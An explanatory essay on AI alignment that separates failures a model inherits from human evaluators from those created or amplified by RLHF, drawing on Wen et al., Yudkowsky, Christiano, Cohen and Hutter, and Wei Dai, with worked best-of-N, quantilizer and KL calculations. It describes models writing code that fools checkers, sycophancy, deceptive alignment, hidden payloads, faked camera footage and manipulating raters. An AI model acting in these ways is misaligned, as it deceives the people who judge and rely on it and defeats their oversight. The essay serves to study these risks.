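# Failures an AI inherits from its human evaluators and failures created by training against them

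## Two ways to be wrong when humans are the judges

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to continue text that people wrote, and later learn to give answers that people rate highly. Human mistakes can get in at either stage, and mistakes from each stage lead to different kinds of failure. This difference matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Many alignment proposals rely on human judgement to train or check an AI, and their defenders sometimes answer criticism by saying that a person in the AI's place would have gone wrong too.

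A model can repeat a mistake it learned from people, or it can learn a new one from being trained to get their approval. Asked how much of the brain people use, a model may answer ten per cent, which is false, because it learned from text written by people who believe it. Asked for a program, a model may write one that fails on difficult inputs, in code so tangled that the person checking it gives up reading and runs a few simple tests instead, all of which pass. Programmers seldom write code that fails only where a checker won't look. The model learned to do this because its training gave high scores to whatever got past the check.

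### How human judgement enters training

Training usually starts with imitation. Developers train the model to assign higher probability to a large body of human text, and often then to a smaller set of answers that people wrote for training. Nobody judges the model's own output at this stage. The model is trained to match what people wrote, and matching a mistake counts as much as matching a correct sentence.

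Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. These people are evaluators, or judges, whose verdicts on an AI's output are used to train or check it. On the public website Chatbot Arena, for instance, users type a prompt, look at answers from two models and pick the better one. Having people rate every output during training would cost far too much, so developers use the ratings they have to train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the first model over many rounds so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

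Optimisation pressure is how hard this process pushes towards high scores. The simplest way to apply it, best-of-N, needs no further training. A developer draws N outputs from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a model answers some question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the scorer always gives "yes" the higher score. Best-of-2 returns "no" only if both draws are "no", so it returns "yes" 75% of the time. Best-of-4 returns "yes" about 94% of the time, even though neither the model nor the scorer has changed.

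KL divergence measures how far the resulting distribution of outputs has moved from a reference distribution, usually that of the model before the pushing began. If Q(x) is the probability of output x under the reference and P(x) its probability now, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all outputs x.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as P puts more weight on outputs that are rare under Q. In the yes/no example, using natural logarithms, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.13 for best-of-2 and 0.46 for best-of-4. During RLHF, developers often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence to keep the model from drifting too far. The KL divergence measures only the size of the change, so it can be the same whether the model's answers got better or worse.

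### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that casual descriptions of RLHF conflate. Its programming experiment provides a concrete example of each.

| Reward | Meaning | In the programming experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, R* | Whether the output is in fact good | The program passes every test in the problem's full suite, about 34 on average |
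| Human reward, R-human | Whether evaluators say it is good | An evaluator with ten minutes, free to run the code, thinks it more likely right than wrong |
| Training reward, R-train | The score that training maximises | The program passes the two simplest tests |

R-train is normally a reward model's prediction, but there were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model here. Wen and colleagues instead built a substitute to match how evaluators worked in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. R-train's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts. Actual correctness predicted those verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49. A model trained on this score therefore learned what evaluators approve of, and it learned correctness only as far as the evaluators could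 see it.

In practice, people have to establish R* too, usually experts with no time limit. In a second experiment, on reading comprehension, Wen and colleagues took the correct answers from groups of three to five people with unlimited time, then gave their own evaluators three minutes. The gap between R* and R-human in such an experiment is therefore the difference between careful and hurried human judgments, and it would not reveal an error that the careful people share.

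### Inherited, created and amplified failures

An inherited failure is an error the AI makes because the humans it learned from make it too, at about the same rate. For example, if one in twenty of the people who write about the subject repeats the ten-per-cent myth, a model that copies them faithfully will repeat it in about one answer in twenty.

A created failure is an error that appears or becomes common because training rewards whatever evaluators approve, including what they approve by mistake. The tangled program is an example. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates several training methods by the main AI's ability and incentive to exploit a helper model, such as a reward model. It rates both imitation and RLHF "medium" for ability, but for incentive it rates imitation "low" and RLHF "high". These ratings are openly subjective and not based on measurements,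 but the reasoning is hard to fault, because a model whose only task is to match human text gains nothing by fooling anyone. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argue about, among other things, whether imitation can be exact enough to keep that advantage.

An amplified failure is a mixed case, in which training makes a bias already present in human judgement more frequent in the AI. The standard example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. If people rate agreeable answers a little too highly, a reward model will learn to do the same, and training will then make agreeable answers more common. For each question, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares the average score that public reward models give to answers that agree with the user with the average for answers that correct the user. Where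 agreement has the higher average, selecting more strongly for high scores should produce more agreement.

Amplified and created failures differ in degree, because every created failure also exploits some weakness in the judges. A failure is best called amplified when the weakness already biases people's ratings of ordinary answers, so that someone could have found it in those ratings before training. If the weakness shows only on outputs that were very rare before training, the failure is better described as created.

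Two human error rates are easy to confuse. People make mistakes as authors, when they write something wrong, and as judges, when they accept something wrong. The false positive rate measures how often judges make this mistake, as the share of wrong outputs they accept as correct. Suppose mathematicians write a subtly fallacious proof once in a thousand attempts, and a referee with an hour to spare accepts 60% of such proofs. A model that faithfully imitates the mathematicians will write fallacious proofs at the same rate they do. A model trained on the referee's verdicts is instead shaped by the 60% acceptance rate. If it can't find sound proofs, subtle fallacies are its best way to win approval, and it may end up writing little else. We therefore learn very little about this second model from the fact that humans make the same mistake.

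The same weakness in human judges can lead to both kinds of failure. Suppose the judges run only simple tests on programs. A reward model trained on their judgments will reward any program that passes simple tests, which is an inherited failure. A model trained against that reward model will then produce mostly programs that pass only simple tests, and this is a created failure because few human programmers would have written such programs.

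### The human-parity defence

Alignment researchers often test a proposal by trying to think of cases where it would fail. In *My research methodology*, Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes alternating between devising a training algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he rules the algorithm out. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* turns this into a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who tries to construct a case where it works badly. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* points out that in worst-case work of this kind, any counterexample counts, however improbable.

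Rules this strict need some limit on what the breaker may use. Christiano rejects a story if it contradicts an assumption about the world that he is willing to rely on, provided he can say precisely why the story's lack of realism excuses the failure. The human-parity defence instead excuses a proposal's failure if a human in the same position would fail too. In some versions, that human is an emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's mind.

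The best defence is that critics should judge a proposal only by the problems it adds. Careful people already misread instructions, fall for bad arguments and act on values they later regret, and they would keep doing so if nobody built the AI. If critics count those problems against a proposal, every proposal fails, as does building nothing, and critics can no longer tell good designs from bad ones.

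Christiano makes a similar reply in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Capability amplification builds a stronger system by combining many copies of a weaker one. He grants that it can't do better than a human thinking for arbitrarily long, but he doesn't find this a strong objection because he expects that humans would eventually reach good enough answers. He also says that the main difficulties with his approach affect rival approaches too. This is a weaker defense, because all the proposals could share a flaw that careful humans, working without any of them, would never encounter.

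In one of Christiano's failure stories in *My research methodology*, an AI learns to predict what its cameras will record if it carries out a given plan. People watch the predicted videos and score them, a second model learns to predict the scores, and the AI then searches for the plan with the best predicted score. If the AI's model of the world is better than the evaluators' understanding of it, there may be plans that gain influence in ways no evaluator could notice and use it to show the cameras convincing fake scenes. The fake footage can look better than footage of any future that could really happen, so the search picks a plan that produces it. Christiano thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain.

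A human who watched the fiction would believe it too. But a careful human planner would almost certainly never have come up with that plan, and without the search there would have been no fiction. The general point, raised in a discussion of the LessWrong essay *ironing out the squiggles*, is that a function that recognises good-looking actions almost perfectly on natural inputs is still unsafe when it is used to guide an enormous search through unnatural ones.

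So anyone making this defence has to compare the AI with a human who writes the answer or makes the plan. If the test were only whether a human judge would accept the output, the defence would excuse every failure that fools people, and those are the failures that critics of RLHF worry about most.

### Three questions for each case

The following questions are this reference's own working test for telling the kinds of failure apart. They are not an established method.

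1. Would a faithful imitator of the humans make the error as often?
2. With the judges held fixed, does the error become more common as optimisation pressure rises?
3. Do the judges themselves miss the error, or only the reward model?

The first question is whether a perfect imitator of human authors would make the error just as often. No such imitator exists, so a model trained only by imitation has to stand in for it. Wen and colleagues had such a model because they trained theirs to imitate existing answers and programs before applying RLHF. They report that evaluators accepted a larger share of wrong outputs after RLHF. The second question is whether the error becomes more common as training pushes harder for the judges' approval. Judging conditions must stay the same for this test, because tired or rushed judges let more errors through whatever the model does. An error is inherited if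 imitators make it just as often and it doesn't grow with this pressure. It is created if imitators hardly ever make it and it spreads under pressure, and amplified if people already lean towards it and pressure makes it more common.

The answer to the third question determines who can catch the problem. Wen and colleagues mention an older system that learned to write summaries by maximising ROUGE, an automatic score for overlap with a reference text. Its summaries were barely readable, so anyone could reject them without special training. The tangled program is harder to deal with because the judges themselves approve it, and having them review more programs in the same way won't help.

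The same error can be inherited in one model and amplified in another. A model that only imitates will repeat the ten-per-cent myth about as often as people do. If the model then goes through RLHF with evaluators who know better, the training should remove the myth. If the evaluators believe the myth, they will rate answers that repeat it more highly, and a model that used to repeat it occasionally may come to repeat it every time. Although that model writes word for word what a mistaken person would write, the failure is still amplified, because no group of people gets it wrong that consistently.

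## Copying a human versus maximising a human's approval

Training a model only to copy people gives it no reward for fooling them. But exact copying may not be achievable, and even an exact copy could go wrong in situations that no person has faced. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a critique of Paul Christiano's capability amplification, and Christiano answered it point by point.

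Capability amplification starts with an agent that imitates a person working for a limited time, at most a day in the version Yudkowsky discusses. Many copies of this agent divide a harder question among themselves, and developers then train a new model to imitate the whole group. Christiano hopes that repeating these two steps will produce very capable models without the kinds of optimisation that make an AI dangerous.

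### What an exact copy avoids

Yudkowsky doubts that the proposal would work, but he values its idea that an exact imitation of a person would be as well aligned as that person. He would be fairly comfortable handing control of the universe to Christiano, or to the researcher Carl Shulman, expecting to get it back later, so he should be equally comfortable with an exact copy of either. He would not trust a reinforcement learner that maximises Christiano's approval, because it could win approval by doing what Christiano wants or by deceiving him, and successful deception would produce the same training signal.

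Yudkowsky is most worried about cases where the judges are much weaker than the system they judge. If the judges have an IQ of 90 and one day each to work, and a far more capable system learns to make them report high numbers, he expects it to manipulate them by default, because people are not secure systems. Christiano agrees that a group of well-meaning agents could end up running an optimiser like this, and that the group would then no longer be aligned. But he thinks misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures and doesn't just happen. He plans to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat.

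This is possible only if difficult thinking can be split into pieces that limited agents can handle. Yudkowsky asks how a series of agents who know arithmetic, and could learn algebra by the end of their one day, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. They might do it by carrying out, step by step, a computation that none of them understands. But then none of them could tell whether the design served a good purpose or a bad one, so their good intentions would have no effect on the result. Christiano thinks experiments on simple, concrete tasks could settle the question.

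The example shows a weakness in the human-parity defence. Even if every agent in the group behaves as a decent person would in its place, the group may still produce something no decent person would choose. A fair test would compare the whole group with a person who understands what the group is making.

### X and only X

Yudkowsky calls the main problem that exact copying avoids "X-and-only-X". Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run each candidate program, check that it solves cubes and count the moves, so a training score is easy to write. Now suppose the winning program also uses memory in a pattern that makes the hardware send out mobile-phone signals. Its score stays the same because it still solves every cube in the same number of moves.

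Here X is solving the cube, and Y is the hidden transmitter. The developers want a program that was optimised only for X. To score that directly, they would have to recognise every possible Y, including those that don't affect anything they measure.

Unlike the tangled code described earlier, which won approval because its faults were hard to see, the transmitter earns no reward in the cube test. The test merely fails to remove it. Christiano's reply helps explain why it might be there. In his terms, reinforcement learning optimises an agent only for X but can produce an agent that pursues Y, whose actions then serve both. Such an agent would write good cube solvers to keep its score high and add the transmitter for its own purposes. Checking whether errors grow with optimisation pressure could miss this kind of failure, since pushing harder for short solutions need not make transmitters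 more common.

An exact copy of an ordinary programmer, asked for a cube solver, would not build a transmitter, because the programmer would not build one. Nobody would have to think of transmitters in advance. Yudkowsky expects safety to take extra time without exact copying, because a careful team would have to solve new basic problems first, while a careless team could start immediately with the cube test as its training score. He thinks difficulties of this kind could very plausibly add two years to development.

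### How a copy can differ from the original

No real copy will be exact, and Yudkowsky argues that the guarantee depends on what kind of inexactness remains. He considers three kinds.

One option is to measure how far the copy's output is from the person's. A long program that differs from the human version by one line is very close by this measure, but that line might switch on the transmitter. Yudkowsky expects the guarantee to disappear quickly if something clever is choosing the differences.

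A copy could also behave exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. It would make more mistakes, but a slightly duller Christiano wouldn't hide a transmitter in a cube solver. If developers somehow knew this was the only difference, Yudkowsky would consider the guarantee pretty good.

The last kind of copy is one that people can't tell apart from a human. Yudkowsky thinks this standard guarantees nothing, though it sounds like the most demanding one, because passing inspection rules out only the differences that inspectors notice, and the dangerous Ys are the ones they miss. For the same reason, he doesn't think people could make an untrusted superintelligence safe by reading its outputs and throwing out the bad ones.

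Standard imitation training doesn't depend on inspectors, because it scores the model against what people wrote. But it barely penalises rare departures from human writing, as Yudkowsky shows with a rough calculation. He imagines an amplified group that exchanges a quadrillion messages, and supposes that an attacker could take over its output by corrupting a billion of them, or one in a million. A dishonest imitator could corrupt that many by moving one millionth of its probability from human messages to harmful ones.

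Suppose developers compare this imitator with an honest one by checking both against real people. Each time, the dishonest imitator has given the person's actual message slightly less probability, by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁶. After n checks, the odds of the dishonest imitator relative to the honest one have fallen by a factor of

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000).

A million checks therefore cut its odds by a factor of only about 2.7, and reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million. Yudkowsky doubles this to fourteen million, because among a million dishonest predictors some would raise their odds through lucky bets. Each check takes a person a day of thinking, so that is about 38,000 years of human work. He wasn't sure of the figure and suspected that every bad predictor might need its own fourteen million checks. Christiano's best guess was that a small, fixed number of checks per bad predictor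 would be enough under plausible assumptions. Neither gave a proof, and Christiano had by then become pessimistic about large collections of predictors anyway.

### What Christiano relies on instead

Yudkowsky also argues that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Building a Go program that beats Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Japanese player, is easier than building one whose moves a scholar couldn't tell from his. A person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. The first AI able to copy people exactly would therefore probably be smarter than any of them, and its developers would need a way to control it before they could use it for alignment.

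Christiano fully agrees with this point, so he doesn't rely on perfect imitation. He hopes to deal with X-and-only-X in two other ways. The first is informed oversight, in which a smarter agent supervises the model and can see some of its reasoning. For example, a second model could be given the first model's internal parameters and produce explanations. The overseer of a cube-solving program should then be able to discover what the strange memory pattern is for. The second is worst-case reliability, which would use methods that find where an agent is most likely to do harm, prove that it won't do harm, or explain its internal workings well enough to show why it won't.

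The smarter overseer would come from amplification, since a group of copies should be more capable than the single model learning from it. With such an overseer, Christiano can accept poor copies. He says they would "mess up all over the place", but that being much less intelligent than the original shouldn't make them misaligned. He considers informed oversight and reliability hard problems, and says he would be largely convinced that he was doomed if either proved impossible.

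This is a reasonable answer to the objection that Christiano's approach needs perfect copies, but it gives up the main attraction of imitation, which is that an exact copy is safe without anyone judging its work. Under informed oversight, safety again depends on an overseer noticing Y, and any Y the overseer misses can survive training. The overseer also has to stay ahead of the model in every round. So even if we should excuse an exact copy's failure because the original person would have failed too, that excuse doesn't automatically extend to Christiano's system.

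### The case that advanced imitators are safe

Yudkowsky fears that an AI good enough to imitate people would be dangerous in itself. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that such an AI probably would not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation, easy to tell apart from a person. An advanced imitator should imitate well, so it should do neither.

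Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary, two of which they take from Yudkowsky. In a 2023 version, he points out that anything able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. The worry is that this inner planner would try to take control of people to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan does not carry it out. If the planner computes which emails a person would send to order computers, no computers arrive until something sends the emails. A model also needs only the kind of planning people do, which is often a bit lazy and doesn't begin by seizing every available resource.

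The researcher David Krueger suggested that "achieve X optimally" may be a simpler description of some human behaviour than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the optimal version. Cohen and Hutter answer that no human has ever taken over the world just to make sure of achieving X, so optimal behaviour in this extreme sense matches nothing in the training data.

Deceptive alignment, which they adapt from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is the objection that gives them the most trouble. Suppose training happens to produce a network containing a subagent, a part with goals of its own. The subagent knows that it is in training and that training would change its parameters if the network imitated people poorly. It therefore lets the network imitate people perfectly until developers deploy it, and only then pursues its own goals. The objection is strong because a deceptive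 network and an honest one look the same throughout training, so developers can't tell which one they have, however good the imitation is.

One of Cohen and Hutter's two replies concerns what the subagent would have to believe. It would exist only because it helps the network make accurate predictions, and each prediction is over in a moment. The simple hypothesis that its choices affect only the current computation explains everything it has observed. To plan for deployment, it would need a much more complicated hypothesis, in which it runs on a computer on Earth and will still exist after the next update.

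Their other reply is that training would gradually remove the subagent. A deceptive network must contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the subagent is useful only for approving that part's answer every time, and a component that always outputs "yes" would do that just as well. Training would therefore tend to repurpose the subagent's parameters for something more useful, and choosing whether to approve an answer wouldn't let the subagent control how they change.

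Cohen and Hutter admit that this second reply is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. The same parameters might serve both the subagent and the part that imitates. In that case, they expect the imitation task to take over those parameters gradually, just as a network trained on pictures and sounds would lose its skill with sounds if training continued on pictures alone. This is plausible, but they support it with reasoning rather than experiments.

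Cohen and Hutter's conclusion also covers less than Yudkowsky's problem. Unlike human extinction, a transmitter in one program would not be an obvious departure from normal human behaviour. They do not claim that an imitator would avoid everyday human mistakes.

According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the closest imitation comes to exploiting a score is overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely. That failure is relatively benign, but imitation stops improving at around human performance. Developers who want more have to add something else, which may bring the danger back. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learning agents that plan far ahead much riskier than imitators, because developers train those agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict such agents without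 heavily burdening imitators.

### Copying people who are not safe themselves

These arguments all assume that the person being copied is safe. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, questioned this assumption in 2018. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and they can fail badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make them fail. Dai sees no reason why human values should be different. He suspects that people behave sensibly only in a small, poorly understood range of situations, and often behave badly outside it.

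An AI that faithfully serves its user could still push the user out of that range. It could give people power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It could invent entertainment far more addictive than today's video games. When someone asks for help with a moral question, it could sincerely offer an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Even trying to find out what people like most could turn into a search for adversarial examples, because the option someone rates highest may exploit a flaw in their judgement.

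Dai also worries about deliberate manipulation. An AI can easily check whether it has changed a person's mind, so learning to manipulate people is a straightforward optimisation problem. It is much less clear how to train an AI to defend people against manipulation, because nobody has a good test that distinguishes it from useful information.

Some of these failures are strictly inherited. If a person would become a tyrant after suddenly gaining great power, an exact copy in the same position would too. Excusing the copy on grounds of human parity ignores how often people end up in that position. Suppose a person decides badly in half of all unfamiliar situations and in one familiar situation in a thousand. If one decision in a hundred is unfamiliar, the person decides badly about 0.6% of the time. If AI changes the world so fast that half of all decisions are unfamiliar, the figure rises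 to about 25%. An exact copy would inherit the person's error rate in each kind of situation, but bad decisions would be about forty times as common because AI had made so many more situations unfamiliar.

If an AI searches for the argument most likely to persuade someone, any mistake that results is at least an amplified failure. It is a created failure if the person would hardly ever have met such an argument otherwise.

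One reply to Dai was that people can notice when a situation is strange and stop to reason about it. Dai accepts that careful reasoning among friends may eventually reach good answers, at least for some people, but he thinks it often goes wrong along the way. Another commenter, cousin_it, argued that instinct is the safeguard against dangerous reasoning, since a grand theory may imply that mass killing is right when people would instinctively reject it. Dai answered with the case of a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures evolve by accident. Instinct is little help in deciding whether it is acceptable to save the game, switch it off and never resume it. He later decided that people should use reasoning and instinct to check each other, though both can be wrong in the same direction.

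A more direct objection is that an AI much smarter than Dai would also see the problem and try to avoid it. In the discussion *What does it mean for human values to be vulnerable to adversarial examples?*, Dai replies that other people may care less about the problem than he does, and that under some alignment schemes their AIs would be as unconcerned as they are. He also isn't sure how he would avoid the problem, even with an aligned AI of his own, if technology kept advancing faster than moral understanding.

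Christiano accepts most of Dai's premises. He agrees that some inputs make people behave badly, and that it is much harder to deliberate well than to manipulate someone's values. He describes their remaining disagreement as a mild one about how important and tractable the various problems are. In his own scheme, he distinguishes people who help train the AI, like an engineer at Google, from people who use it, like a visitor to Google's website. For the AI to be aligned at all, the trainers' weaknesses have to be solved, partly by training them better and partly by using them in ways that tolerate their remaining flaws. He treats the users' weaknesses as a separate problem, with possible remedies that include research into how values become corrupted, AIs that are good at helping people work out what they really want, and changes to institutions.

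### Maximising the ratings people give

In 2022 Yudkowsky made a stronger claim about approval in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that human raters make errors regular enough to describe briefly and predict. An AI that learned perfectly what people approve of would learn these errors too, because predicting ratings accurately requires predicting the raters' mistakes. Yudkowsky says that if the AI then maximised the predicted ratings perfectly, it would kill the people who gave them.

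Christiano's 2015 thought experiment shows what learning the errors means. A system for labelling videos could learn to predict the label a person would give, or it could learn to recognise objects roughly as people do. On ordinary videos, both approaches give the same labels. But suppose a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. The system that predicts people's labels may answer "apple". A powerful search for the videos most likely to be labelled "apple" would find bribes, threats and tricks, even if none had appeared in the training data.

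Random errors are much less of a problem. Neural networks can learn to read handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one. One proposal for protecting an AI against a few bad ratings is to split the ratings into thirty parts and train a separate model on every possible choice of ten. Twenty bad ratings can spoil at most twenty parts, so at least one model learns only from clean data, and developers reject any action that even one model rates as unacceptable. This would take about thirty million models, and its proposer meant it only as an illustration. It would also fail against the errors Yudkowsky has in mind, because no part is clean if raters make the same mistake throughout the data.

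Yudkowsky's conclusion depends heavily on the word "perfectly". In practice, developers limit how far RLHF moves a model from ordinary human text. Threatening the raters would be a large move, so we can reasonably expect a model to flatter them long before it threatens them. But a small move can still do harm, and a model trained on the internet already knows a lot about how to fool people. His claim is convincing for an ideal maximiser, but it doesn't show how close a given training run comes to producing one.

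He also cautions against taking much comfort from good behaviour during training. Developers can't let a possibly misaligned AI take lethal actions to see whether raters would spot them. They have to train it under safe conditions and hope that what it learns carries over to dangerous ones. Raters may do well on everything they see in training and still be easy to fool later.

### Which human makes a fair comparison

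Yudkowsky's standard for success is lower than his pessimism might suggest. He writes for MIRI that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He doesn't require perfect values or proof of safety, so ordinary human failings would matter little in an exact copy of a trustworthy person. He thinks it is fair to compare an AI with that person doing the work and making the decisions, but not with a person rating the work of something much smarter, because he expects any human in that role to fail.

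Cohen and Hutter can use a broader baseline because they ask only whether an imitator would take over the world and let humanity die, which almost no human would do. That baseline works much less well for everyday errors, which depend a great deal on which person the AI copies and how careful that person is.

Christiano compares the AI with a human who has unlimited time to think. He excuses an AI for being less clever than this person, but not for harmful optimisation. His distinction between trainers and users also limits the human-parity defence. If an AI faithfully helps a user who has bad values, Christiano would look for a solution outside alignment. But if it goes wrong because its trainers were easy to fool, the alignment method has failed, even though other people in their place would have been fooled too.

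Dai would choose a safer human than any who exists, such as an emulated person living in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, with other people for company and no powerful agents trying to manipulate them. He suggests giving an AI the ultimate goal of doing what a group of such people would want after long reflection. In the meantime, the AI could learn from real people, and later correct for any corruption in their values. Even an accurate emulation would not meet this standard if it were suddenly put in charge of the world.

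Dai also compares whole outcomes with those of a world without AI. An aligned AI that speeds up technology more than moral understanding could leave people worse off than they would be with no AI, even if it did better than an unaligned AI would have. By this standard, an AI is at fault for putting people in situations they can't handle, even if they then make only the mistakes people have always made.

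## How selection multiplies a rare human error

Even a weak search for approval, such as best-of-N selection from ordinary, human-quality drafts, can change which mistakes get past a judge.

As a made-up example, suppose that people answering a hard question write a correct draft 90% of the time, a plainly wrong one 9.9% of the time and a persuasively wrong one 0.1% of the time. A judge ranks the plainly wrong drafts below all the correct ones, but ranks the persuasively wrong drafts above the correct ones, perhaps because a false argument can leave out awkward details that a true one has to include.

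A perfect imitator of these people is wrong 10% of the time, and the judge catches 99% of its errors. If a developer draws N drafts from the imitator and keeps the one the judge ranks highest, that draft is plainly wrong only if every draft is, which has probability 0.099^N. It is persuasively wrong if even one draft is, which has probability 1 − 0.999^N.

| Drafts drawn (N) | Plain error | Persuasive error | Any error | Share of errors the judge catches |
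|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 10% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 24% |
| 16 | almost 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | almost none |
| 100 | almost 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% | almost none |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 63% | 63% | almost none |

Here, having the judge choose among three drafts cuts the error rate from 10% to 0.4%, because the judge is good at rejecting plain errors. After that, each extra draft makes the result worse, even though the judge rates the winners higher and higher. Experiments that optimize hard against learned reward models show a similar rise and fall in quality.

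At N = 100, the AI is wrong slightly less often than a person, so it passes a human-parity test based on total errors. But someone who relies on the judge is much worse off, because 9.5% of the best-of-100 drafts the judge accepts are wrong, about 86 times the 0.11% or so when people write the drafts. An AI can match the human error rate while making far more errors that nobody detects, so a fair test of parity has to count undetected errors separately.

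The judge's false positive rate also rises from 1% to almost 100%, even though the judge hasn't changed. That rate depends on the mix of errors the judge sees as well as the judge's skill, so developers can't measure it on human work and assume it will hold for an optimised AI. This is a created failure by the definitions used here. The persuasive errors were there from the start, but only about one in a thousand human drafts contained one.

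The example depends on the judge preferring persuasive errors to correct answers. If the judge couldn't tell them apart and picked at random among the drafts that looked right, the error rate would settle at about 0.11%, no matter how many drafts the developer drew. Selection multiplies an error only when it tends to score higher than correct answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* expresses this condition as a covariance.

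### Limits on what selection can do

Best-of-N can return only a draft that it has drawn. If p is the chance that one draft has some property, the chance that at least one of N drafts has it is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np.

Best-of-N therefore raises the probability of any outcome at most N-fold, whatever the judge prefers. It comes close to this limit when the outcome is rare and the judge ranks it highest. In the example, persuasive errors become almost 16 times as common at N = 16 and about 95 times as common at N = 100.

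This gives the human-parity defence some support. If people would write a catastrophic draft once in a billion attempts, best-of-1,000 will return one at most once in a million times. But the human rate is hard to know, because nobody can check a billion drafts, and the judge wouldn't recognise the catastrophic ones anyway.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises a design by Jessica Taylor that builds this kind of limit into an agent. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, for example one weighted by how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, which measures how well their likely results serve the agent's goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Taylor shows that a 0.1-quantilizer, which picks from the top 10%, does at most 10 times as much expected harm as simply following the base distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer,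 the limit is 100 times.

The general bound follows from how the agent picks. Let Q(x) be the probability of action x under the base distribution. The quantilizer keeps actions whose probabilities add up to q, then scales those probabilities up so that they add up to 1. No action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/q. If P(x) is the new probability and the cost c(x) is never negative, then

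Σ P(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ Q(x)c(x).

Suppose an AI's goal is to reduce cancer rates, and its designers forgot to mention other diseases. A maximiser might increase the rate of some other terminal illness so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. Hardly anyone would think of doing this, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour would be unlikely to do it either. An agent that aims only for a good-enough result might build a maximiser to get it. Taylor's quantilizer may avoid this problem too, because it will seldom build a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution.

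The quantilizer's limit still allows a lot of harm. In the invented example, the top 1% of drafts contains every persuasive error, so a 0.01-quantilizer returns a draft with one 10% of the time. This is exactly 100 times the human rate and slightly worse than best-of-100. The advantage is that the designer can choose the largest possible multiple in advance.

MIRI acknowledges that the results depend strongly on the choice of base distribution, and that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the increases in risk multiply across choices. Suppose a disaster requires three separate bad choices, each of which people make once in a thousand times. People then cause the disaster once in a billion attempts. An agent that picks from the top 1% at every step could make each bad choice one time in ten and cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts, a million times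 as often as people do.

### What a KL limit allows

The KL divergence that developers penalise in RLHF is easy to work out for best-of-N. Let u be the share of the model's drafts that the judge ranks below a given draft. For a single random draft, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N drafts, its density is N·u^(N−1), which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio under best-of-N:

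log N + (N − 1)·E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The last step uses E[log u] = −1/N for the highest of N draws. The calculation assumes that no two drafts tie. Ties can only reduce the divergence, so log N − (N − 1)/N is the most that best-of-N can produce. This maximum is 1.8 for N = 16, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

A small KL divergence can allow a large change in the rate of a rare error. If we count only whether the winning draft is correct, plainly wrong or persuasively wrong, the KL divergence at N = 100 is about 0.44, almost the same as in the earlier yes/no example, where best-of-4 raised "yes" from 50% to 94%. Anyone using the model would notice that shift in a common answer, but they could easily miss a 95-fold increase in a rare and persuasive error.

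The two changes count the same in KL divergence because it depends on the logarithm of the change in probability. Making a one-in-a-thousand outcome certain gives a KL divergence of only the natural log of 1,000, or about 6.9. In a 500-word answer, that averages less than 0.014 per word.

A KL limit also doesn't set a fixed cap on how many times more likely a rare outcome can become. Raising an outcome's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred can add as little as 0.15 nats of KL divergence. Best-of-N would need about ten million drafts to do the same, but reinforcement learning could in principle use all the divergence the limit allows on that one outcome.

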